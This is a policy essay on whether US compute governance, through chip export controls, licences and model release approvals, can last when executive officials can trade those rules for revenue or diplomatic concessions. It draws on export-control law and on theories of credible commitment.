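# How durable is compute governance when officials can trade its rules away?

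## What is compute governance, and when is a rule durable?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the processing power, or compute, that developers need to train and run models. Nearly all of that power comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Governments can count the chips, restrict who may buy them, or set conditions on purchases. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, and in 2026 it also began to intervene in the release of finished models.

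Executive officials can change most of these American rules on their own authority, and in 2025 they did so on terms that included payment. In April the Trump administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built to fit under earlier limits. The administration lifted the halt in July and then announced that it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December it approved a stronger chip, the H200, for selected Chinese customers, again for a share of the revenue. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite the approval, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Such trades are a problem for anyone who hopes to limit the dangers of AI by controlling chips, because a rule that officials can exchange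 for revenue, investment or diplomatic concessions may no longer be in force when the danger it addresses arrives.

### Why chips are a convenient point of control

Researchers had discussed hardware as a lever over AI since at least 2018, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen people at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave the idea its standard form. The paper compares compute with the other two things a developer needs to build a model, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, and failed. A chip is a physical object. While one user runs a computation on it, nobody else can use that capacity,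 and whoever holds the chip can cut others off, most simply by unplugging it.

Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability and add three more. Large AI projects are detectable, since they use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. The supply chain is also concentrated, with fewer than three suppliers at several steps.

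Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, was above 90 per cent when they wrote. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced chips that Nvidia and others design. Its share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026). Chip design is probably the weakest of these bottlenecks, because Google designs its own AI chips, which make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute according to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

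Those figures also support the claim that outsiders can count chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, works from financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and converts every chip into a common unit, the Nvidia H100. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100s. An earlier count, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was more than 15 million, and Epoch AI estimated that those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the total, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025.

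Ownership is easier to count than use, though. The Chinese figure excludes both smuggled chips, which one estimate put at over 100,000 in 2024, and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that a company that could not legally buy an Nvidia processor could still rent time on one in another country. The Commerce Department introduced a rule against this in November 2026. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of capacity to companies from countries under US arms embargoes.

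Sastry and colleagues list three ways a government could use compute as a lever. Visibility means knowing who is building what, for instance through an international chip registry. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects or countries and away from others. Enforcement means getting people to obey prohibitions, and one of the more speculative examples is a technical lock that would stop a risky training run unless several parties agreed to it. The group of nineteen disagreed about which of these policies would be desirable.

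Since 2024 governments have pursued allocation much harder than the other two. Visibility has had a mixed record. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that rule is in force. An American order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked it. Both thresholds count only training compute, but Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that developers now also gain capability by using more compute when a model runs, such as by letting it reason longer or try many times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the developer compensates with more compute when the model runs. None of the threshold regimes in Ansari's survey places any obligation on that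 stage.

### Export controls, licences and release approvals

Three instruments matter most for American policy. An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. Its safety purpose would be to limit how many actors can build the most dangerous systems, which would allow more time to develop safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of the chip controls as the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime". But the controls don't themselves provide three abilities that, according to the paper, such a regime assumes: checking how a buyer uses the chips, noticing when a shipment goes on to a third country, and stopping a barred party from getting equivalent capacity through the cloud.

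A licence is the permission that an export control requires, and officials can attach conditions to it. For safety, they might require the buyer to secure the data centre against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), accept inspections, or report large training runs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar "safety-conditioned export framework", on the ground that export control already works by conditional access. But officials can also make payment a condition, which makes a licence easy to sell.

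Release approval is government permission, formal or informal, that a developer needs in practice before making a model widely available. It could give evaluators time to test a model before millions of people have it. The American version grew out of an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a top model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require licences before any foreign person could use the two most advanced models of Anthropic, a leading developer. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone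 (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Think tanks on the right and the left have since described the result in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it de facto involuntary licensing, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

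All three instruments can serve national security, trade or AI safety, and these aims diverge more often than official statements suggest. A security official wants China to have less compute than the United States. A trade official wants sales, investment and something to offer in negotiations. Someone worried about AI safety wants nobody, Americans included, to build or release a dangerous system, and a ban on chip sales to China does nothing about a reckless laboratory in California. The June order leaves a similar gap. Its framework covers a model because of its "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was dangerous in some other way could fall outside it.

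That last use offends people who designed the controls. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation", when they were already part of trade talks with Beijing. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, think the drift toward bargaining began earlier, when Washington wrote thresholds for chips and training runs without settling what harm they were meant to prevent. When the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era scheme that rationed chips by country, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy and hardly discussed the risks of misuse.

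### Personalised politics, transactional politics and deal-driven reversal

Jennifer Lind, who studies international relations at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that the 15 per cent arrangement reflected "political whim and personalist politics" rather than calculation about Chinese military power.

Personalised politics is government in which outcomes depend on access to a leader more than on offices and procedures. Transactional politics is government in which officials exchange decisions for specific benefits, whether to the treasury, the country or the leader. Politics can be transactional without being personalised, as when an agency sells export licences to anyone at a published price. A president who spares a friend's company and takes nothing in return is practising only personalised politics. The H20 arrangement had elements of both. According to Chatham House's *Trump's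 AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), President Trump said he had brokered a "little deal" at a White House meeting with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

A deal-driven reversal is a change to a rule made in exchange for a benefit unrelated to the risk the rule addresses. If a buyer wins a licence by agreeing to inspections, the change is ordinary regulation, because inspections bear on the risk of diversion. A levy of fifteen per cent on a chip's revenue has no effect on what the chip can do in a Chinese military laboratory, so allowing exports in exchange for it is a deal-driven reversal. This is Chatham House's central criticism. It argues that the exports should stop altogether if the danger is unacceptable, and that a levy only suggests that companies can "pay their way out".

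However, not every reversal that comes with a payment is deal-driven. Officials may have decided on the merits that a control was too strict and taken the money afterwards. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about timing and reasons, and the administration did offer reasons.

### Four ways a rule can fail

Repeal is the most visible way a rule can fail. An official or a legislature removes the rule's text, as happened to the reporting requirement for large training runs. Postponement is a milder form of repeal.

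A waiver leaves the text of a rule in place but exempts someone from it. The H20 and H200 licences were waivers in this sense, because they allowed particular sales while the general restrictions on advanced chips remained. One waiver may be reasonable, but after enough of them the rule binds only those who did not ask for an exemption or could not pay for one.

Non-enforcement is harder to see from outside because nothing official changes. The authority stops inspecting, drops investigations or lets penalties lapse. Chip smuggling alone does not prove that this has happened, because similar numbers of chips will be smuggled whether an agency has too few inspectors or has been told not to enforce the rules. Only the record of investigations opened and closed can distinguish the two cases.

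Selective application means that officials hold one firm to a rule and spare another in the same position, either to favour one company or to put pressure on another. When Anthropic had to withdraw its models in June 2026, observers wondered whether the government was singling it out. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for approval, which Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took as evidence that the policy reached beyond one company. This weakens the suspicion but doesn't remove it, because two firms can face the same requirement on very different terms. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions "without clear rules", and without a written rule it is hard to say what equal treatment would have been.

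### A test of durability

Durability is how likely a rule is to stay in force and be applied while the risk that justified it persists. Three questions test for it:

1. Does the rule stay in force?
2. Do officials apply it alike to favoured and disfavoured firms?
3. Does it change only when evidence about the risk changes?

Whether a rule stays in force depends partly on its legal form. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance cases, found that statutes are slow to pass but durable, while administrative measures are quick to adopt but easy to revoke. Its cases include exceptions. Some executive measures on transparency persisted from one administration to the next, while the EU put duties for high-risk AI systems into legislation and then deferred many of them to December 2027. Legal form is also a poor guide to whether a rule is applied equally, because officials can enforce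 a statute as unevenly as an administrative measure.

The requirement about evidence is the most demanding, and it separates a durable rule from a merely rigid one. Suppose the Commerce Department bans a chip and later learns that Chinese firms can make an equal one at home. Loosening the ban would then pass the test, because the ban would no longer keep Chinese buyers from getting a chip that good. Real evidence is rarely this clear. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI compute than Nvidia does, measured by the chips' rated performance. That might show that the controls are futile. But Epoch AI attributes the change to the pause in Nvidia's exports after the H20 restrictions, so it might equally show that the controls were working and Chinese buyers had to take what they could get.

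A clear purpose also helps a rule last. Gupta and Reddie argue that because nobody had defined the "weaponization" of AI, "no stable evidentiary burden" stood in the way of the H200 approval. They seem right about the burden of proof, but they seem to slightly overstate how unclear the purpose was. As they acknowledge, the October 2022 controls had a stated aim, which was to slow China's military modernisation. But the controls included no measure of how far a given chip would advance that modernisation, or of when the danger had passed.

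A rule can meet all three conditions and still be a bad one. Gupta and Reddie give the example of Ukraine's army, which runs small AI models at scale on boards roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Even a durable ban on top chips would not affect such weapons. Rules can also be costly. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that strict controls may achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Its premise that AI progress had plateaued has not held up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose figures Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated cyberattack as the best one eighteen months earlier. But the lost sales are a real cost however fast AI progresses.

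For reasons like these, Sastry and colleagues recommended that governments periodically review the list of controlled technologies and add procedural safeguards to every control. Someone must therefore have the power to loosen a rule when the evidence changes. Unless the law limits the grounds for using that power, an official who has been offered something in return can use it too.

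## Which legal powers let officials reverse a rule quickly?

For chips, Congress gave the president that power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute behind American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President*, "the President shall control" exports of items under American jurisdiction, whether the seller is American or foreign. The next section assigns most of the work to the secretary of commerce, who keeps lists of controlled items and of foreign organisations that threaten national security. The secretary also requires licences, attaches conditions to them, suspends or revokes them, and creates exceptions "as warranted". ECRA has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, whereas earlier export statutes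 expired unless Congress renewed them.

Congress let the executive decide which chips to control and how strictly, so a president can loosen chip controls on China without meeting the much tighter conditions that apply to countries the secretary of state has found to support terrorism. Those conditions tie decisions to evidence about the danger. Before officials license militarily significant goods to such a country, they must give three congressional committees 30 days' notice and an analysis of the effect on its military capabilities. To lift the finding, the president must certify either that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed or that it has supported no terrorism for six months. In both cases, the president must also report that its government has promised not to support terrorism in future.

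The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency of about 500 people, runs the system day to day through the Export Administration Regulations.

### How a licence application moves through the government

The procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995 and which has since been amended. Within nine days of receiving an exporter's application, BIS must decide it, return it, ask for more information, or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, each of which may review any application. The departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Only a department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulations. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

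If the departments disagree, the application climbs a ladder:

1. The Operating Committee, with officials from all four departments, discusses it. The chair, whom the secretary of commerce appoints, normally decides alone, within 14 days.
2. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. Its members are assistant secretaries, with Commerce in the chair, and they decide by majority vote within 11 days.
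3. A dissenting department has another five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, where the four cabinet secretaries vote within 11 days.
4. The head of a department that loses there has five days to appeal to the president.

These limits add up to 90 days, the order's deadline for settling an application or referring it to the president. Some steps, such as checks on the buyer, don't count toward the 90 days, and actual waits can be far longer. Timura and Toussaint (2026) report in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that processing times in 2025 reached their highest level in more than 30 years.

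No department has a veto at any step. If Defense thinks a sale is dangerous, it can slow the licence and escalate the decision, but to stop the sale it has to persuade Commerce or the president, or win a vote. Even an agreed licence condition may not last. Officials from the reviewing departments told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that BIS had sometimes removed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

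The ladder is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on an executive order that a president can amend. In ECRA, Congress only expressed its "sense" that licensing should be consistent with the order, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The order governs applications, but the rules for judging them can come from elsewhere. Under a 1977 order written for an earlier export statute, the president may send the secretary of commerce "specific directives" at any time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives two recent examples of direction from above in its *News and Updates*. BIS described its January 2026 rule on the H200 as following an announcement by President Trump, and its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

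### Five levers and how fast they work

*Changing the review policy.* A review policy sets the default answer to an application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application without that presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. It took effect on January 15, the day it was published and 38 days after the president's announcement. The rule added security conditions, including that buyers must screen their own customers and that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. But even an exporter who meets every condition gets only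 what BIS calls a "discretionary" review, in which officials can still approve or refuse the application.

Under the rules, an export licence can take up to 90 days to obtain, or much less if nobody objects, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can revoke it immediately. The bureau's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* says all licences are subject to revocation "in whole or in part, without notice". Exporters therefore have reason to stay on good terms with the government after they receive a licence. Timura and Toussaint, who advise exporters, recommend linking proposed chip sales to the administration's priorities, such as getting other countries to adopt American AI technology. This is ordinary advice from trade lawyers, but it suggests that they expect licensing decisions to depend on more than the security analysis.

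*Listing or delisting an entity.* The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. A committee of the same four departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, controls the list. Under the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee must vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal, and it can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. This is the only part of the system where loosening controls is harder than tightening them. The protection is weak, however, because a department that fails to get a name removed can appeal through the same process as for licences, where majorities decide and the president has the final say.

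Officials can also change which companies the list restricts without adding or removing names. In September 2025, BIS gave one day's notice before extending the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. According to Timura and Toussaint, this restricted tens of thousands more firms. BIS suspended the rule about a month later, after trade talks between President Trump and President Xi of China.

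ECRA lets BIS announce a licence requirement either by amending a regulation or "individually by specific notice". BIS gives specific notice by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular export now needs a licence, even if the item was not on any control list the day before. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) explains that BIS may send these letters before issuing a formal rule, as it did with chip companies before the October 2022 controls. A lawyer quoted in the article complained that the letters did not treat everyone equally, which is a natural risk when a rule is addressed to a single company.

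BIS can also use letters to restrict many exports quickly. In May 2025 it sent a series of letters restricting sales to China of chip-design software, certain chemicals and machinery. It also suspended some existing licences, and was still sending letters when Export Compliance Daily published *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025). The June 2026 licence requirement for Anthropic's models also came by letter. ECRA does not require BIS to publish these letters, so BIS can presumably withdraw one without publishing a notice.

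Officials can announce that they will no longer enforce a rule, and the announcement takes effect the same day. In May 2025 the administration said it would no longer enforce the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, part of the AI Diffusion Framework. The requirement was still in the regulations in January 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026). An older licence requirement also stayed in force for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips go. Some exporters evidently read the announcement too broadly, because Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, was warning them a year later not to treat it as a "blanket safe harbor".

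Officials have left one rule unenforced but have continued to penalize violations of others. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, about $252 million for unlicensed shipments to China. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows.

### Why outsiders can do little about it

To change a rule, most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act. They publish a proposal, take public comments, and usually wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary, and the agency has to show that it considered the evidence.

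ECRA exempts export controls from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements. According to the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure*, "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" the act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with exceptions for penalty cases. BIS cited the exemption when it issued the H200 rule without proposing it first, taking comments or delaying its effective date. BIS can still invite comments, as it did for the ownership rule of September 2025, but that rule was already in force when the comment period began. The loss of judicial review probably matters more for durability, because officials seldom have to show a judge that a change followed from new evidence about the risk.

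The exemption has decent reasons behind it. Months of notice before a ban would give buyers time to stockpile, and some of the evidence is secret. When President Clinton revised the controls on encryption in 1996, he found that courts could not examine whether foreign products were comparable without exposing classified information. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the H200 rule by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But the exemption doesn't depend on urgency or secrecy, so it protects a chip rule that officials relaxed for revenue as much as one they tightened after an intelligence report.

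Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that courts still have limited power to intervene. They can hear constitutional claims and claims that BIS has plainly broken a clear and specific prohibition in the statute. She says two earlier challenges to BIS's authority failed because the plaintiffs could not point to any such prohibition. A claim that officials loosened a control for a bad reason would have the same problem.

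Secrecy makes even that kind of claim hard to put together. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires officials to withhold licence applications and decisions from the public unless the secretary of commerce, who is also in charge of licences, finds that release is in the national interest. A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, explains that applicants hear the outcome but not the details of the departments' concerns. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reports that BIS has also restricted the public sessions of its technical advisory committees, where industry comments on new regulations.

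Congress gets more information than the public but can do little with it. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand licensing records, so the opposition party has access. However, members may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that secrecy harms the national interest. The president must explain proposed changes in the regulations to one committee in each chamber beforehand, but doesn't need either committee's consent.

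In August 2025 Congress added a requirement to report on licence applications, including the buyer, the value and the decision. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing* suggest that the report covers only buyers in arms-embargoed countries who are on the Entity List or a similar list of military users. The H200 rule excludes sales to such buyers, so licences under it seem to fall outside the report.

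### Two legal limits on selling permission

Officials who want to charge for a licence face two prohibitions. ECRA, at section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code, provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application, whether for submitting, processing or considering it. The Constitution's Export Clause also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State".

The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. Fortune's *There's a small problem with Trump's export deal with Nvidia and AMD* (2025) cites two cases that businesses won. In *United States v. IBM* the Court rejected a tax on insurance for goods bound for export, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* it rejected a charge on exports passing through American ports. So the government can't escape the clause by taxing a service that exporters need instead of the goods themselves, or by calling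 a tax a fee. A genuine user fee is allowed, but it has to match the value of the government's services to the exporter, which a percentage of the cargo's value rarely does.

The 15 per cent arrangement of August 2025 for Nvidia's H20 chip conflicted with the fee ban, because the president had made the payment a condition of the licences. The constitutional objection was less certain. Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) that the clause restrains Congress, whereas here the president was doing the charging. That defence looks weak, because the power to tax belongs to Congress, and a president acting without its authority should have less freedom than Congress. A better argument for the government is that Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, and if they go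 straight to China, nobody exports them "from any State". Dong notes that some cases support this narrow reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

### How the 25 per cent duty works

In January 2026 the administration replaced direct payment with two legal instruments, a BIS rule and a tariff proclamation. The rule offers case-by-case review only for exports *from the United States*, after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample of each shipment. The presumption of denial still applies to the same chips if they are shipped from Taiwan, so sellers have to bring them into the United States first. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a White House proclamation that took effect on the same day as the rule, imposes a 25 per cent duty on the chips when they enter. Importers can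 often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out such refunds.

On paper, this complies with both prohibitions. BIS charges nothing for the licence, and customs officers collect the money under a different statute, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The charge also falls on an import, and the Export Clause doesn't mention imports. Section 232 lets a president impose duties on imports that threaten national security. The threat stated in the proclamation is dependence on foreign factories, since the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs.

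But the duty barely affects that dependence. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry, the public sector and any other use that the secretary of commerce thinks helpful to the domestic supply chain. Almost the only chips left to tax are those bound for China, which enter the United States only because BIS requires them to be tested there. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what Section 232 authorises.

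Its analysts, who write for both parties in Congress, call the scheme's legality debatable. They note that defenders could argue the duty doesn't match the licences exactly, since it might cover some chips for domestic use and would miss China-bound chips made in American factories. Defenders could also point out that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court ruling may have weakened that deference. The analysts found no court decisions on the fee ban.

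Dong is much firmer. She considers the duty an illegal licence fee that the government has merely moved from licensing to customs. She also thinks it may violate the Export Clause. The administration can no longer argue that the chips don't leave for China from an American state, because it now routes them through the United States.

Dong seems to have the better case on substance, mainly because the duty is meant to reduce American reliance on foreign chips but exempts nearly every foreign chip that Americans use, which is hard to explain. The government has the stronger case on form, and a court could go either way because there is no precedent on the fee ban. The design may last without a court upholding it, though, because the companies that pay have little reason to sue. If they won, the government could refuse the licences.

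The duty at least required a formal finding and a public proclamation. Most of the other levers require less.

| Lever | Legal basis | Who decides | Notice required | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the review policy | ECRA, §§ 4812–4813 | BIS, under the president's direction | Advance notice to two congressional committees; no public comment | Injured parties, but only on constitutional grounds or for breach of a clear statutory ban |
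| Grant or revoke a licence | ECRA, §§ 4813 and 4815; Executive Order 12981 | BIS after review by State, Defense and Energy; the president on final appeal | None to the public | Reviewing departments can appeal upwards; applicants can appeal a denial within BIS |
| List or delist an entity | ECRA, § 4813; Supplement No. 5 to Part 744 | Interagency committee; the president on final appeal | Publication of the change; no public comment | Member departments can appeal upwards; a listed entity can ask for removal but cannot appeal a refusal |
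| Send an "is informed" letter | ECRA, § 4813(a)(15) | BIS, sometimes after a committee decision | A letter to the company | The recipient, on the same narrow grounds as for a review policy |
| Announce non-enforcement | Discretion over enforcement | BIS or its political superiors | None | Hardly anyone, since courts seldom review a choice not to enforce |
| Impose the 25 per cent duty | Trade Expansion Act, Section 232 | The president, after a finding by the secretary of commerce | A published proclamation | Importers and perhaps their competitors |

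## Why is it hard for a government to commit to a discretionary rule?

An official who holds these levers can promise not to use them, but others have little reason to believe the promise, since the official will still hold them when a tempting offer arrives. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the person who made it can't break it or would suffer for breaking it. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied how governments make such commitments. They mostly studied inflation, public debt and tariffs, but much of their reasoning applies to chip controls.

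### Why honest officials break good promises

A government's commitment can fail even when no official is corrupt. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best available policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule, because people act today on what they expect the government to do later. This holds even if everyone agrees on the goal and officials understand exactly what their policies do.

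Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams. The government announces that it will build no dams. People expect it to change its mind if enough of them build, so they build houses anyway, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Building the dams was sensible given the houses, but the government would have done better with a law against building houses on the plain.

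The mathematics is short. Write *S* for social welfare, *x*<sub>1</sub> for what people do in the first period, and *p*<sub>2</sub> for the government's policy in the second. By the second period *x*<sub>1</sub> has already happened, so an official with discretion treats it as fixed. But people chose *x*<sub>1</sub> with an eye to *p*<sub>2</sub>. The official therefore ignores the term

(∂*x*<sub>1</sub>/∂*p*<sub>2</sub>) × (d*S*/d*x*<sub>1</sub>),

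which is the effect of the later policy on earlier choices, multiplied by the effect of those choices on welfare. Discretion gives the best result only if this term is zero. Otherwise the best plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that officials will want to abandon it partway through. In the authors' main application, officials who are free to trade a little inflation for lower unemployment end up with more inflation and the same unemployment, because people see the inflation coming.

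A government could face the same problem with a chip ban as with a refusal to protect houses built on a flood plain. A chip company might expect a ban on sales to China to give way, and so order a large batch for Chinese customers anyway. Once the chips are in a warehouse, the ban would cost the company far more than it did when the government announced it. An official who weighs the costs again at that point may well grant the licence, even though the company would never have ordered the chips if it had expected the ban to hold.

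Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see when an official departed from them, and procedures that made changes slow except in emergencies. They suggested, among other things, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. The H200 rule, by contrast, took little more than a month. Waiting two years to tighten a control would be dangerous because AI models improve so quickly. A delay before loosening one would be less dangerous, though exporters would still lose sales if the control turned out to be pointless.

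### What the English Crown's lenders learned

A ruler can make promises believable by building a reputation for keeping them or by accepting constraints that make them hard to break. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, write that they have "very seldom observed" reputation being enough on its own. Reputation works while a ruler cares about future bargains. A king who may lose his throne in a war cares much less about them, so he would rather keep the money by defaulting today than be able to borrow later.

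The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England are their main case. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 from London lenders for one year at 10 per cent, but the Crown did not repay it until 1628. The Crown also sold "dispensations", which allowed a named person to ignore a particular law. It often threatened to enforce regulations it had neglected for years so that people would buy exemptions. In 1624 Parliament banned the sale of monopolies over existing businesses, but the Crown found ways around the ban. The Stuarts also dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

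After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. It also gave the king enough revenue to govern, so he had much less reason to break his promises. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s, which suggests that lenders came to see the government as a much safer borrower.

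Historians have disputed how much of this the revolution caused. Critics cited in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) argue that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not improve sharply afterwards. The article defends a constitutional explanation but bases it on a different set of reforms.

North and Weingast argue that the king gained from limits on his power, because they let him borrow enough to fight France. They stress that a constitution lasts only if the main parties have reasons to keep to it. Even on this account, the comparison with chip controls is discouraging in one respect, because a president who gave up discretion over chip exports would get no loan in return. The people a safety rule protects are scattered across the world, many don't know the rule exists, and none of them pays for it.

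### Counting the people who must agree

After 1688 the king needed someone else's consent. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, turned this idea into a general theory of when policies change. His term "veto player" means a person or body that must agree to a change, and "veto point" has the same meaning here.

His argument can be shown on a chart with the strictness of chip controls on one axis and the size of China's trade concessions on the other. The present policy is a point on the chart, and so is each player's favourite policy. A player prefers any policy that is closer to their favourite than the present one is, so the policies they would accept in its place fill a circle around their favourite. A player who decides alone can move policy anywhere inside their own circle, but two players who must agree can move it only to where their circles overlap.

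Adding a player whose consent is required can shrink the set of changes that every player would accept or leave it the same size, but can't enlarge it. The set also shrinks as the players' preferred policies move further apart. But a divided body that votes by majority can form different majorities for different changes, so, other things being equal, a badly split legislature makes a rule easier to change than a united one does.

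Tsebelis notes that where one person decides, policy follows that person's wishes, so it changes when the leader changes their mind or a successor takes over. Adding offices may not help. Two players who want the same policy will accept the same changes to current policy, so the second adds no constraint. The four departments that review chip licences restrain a president only as far as the president tolerates disagreement, because the president can dismiss all four secretaries.

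Comparative research on personalist rule focuses on this loss of independence. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz measure how personal a regime is partly by whether the leader controls appointments and whether the ruling party's top committee merely approves the leader's decisions. Under such a leader the committee still meets and votes, but in Tsebelis' terms it is no longer a separate player, so his theory would predict unstable policy. That prediction applies only loosely to the United States, because the three scholars studied autocracies, while an American president faces elections and judges the president cannot dismiss.

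### Procedures that bind later officials

Legislators who hand a decision to an agency know that someone else may later control the agency. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) distinguishes agency drift, in which civil servants depart from the policy Congress agreed on, from political drift, in which an elected official such as the president pulls the agency away from that policy. The deal-driven reversals of 2025 would be political drift if they departed from what Congress intended.

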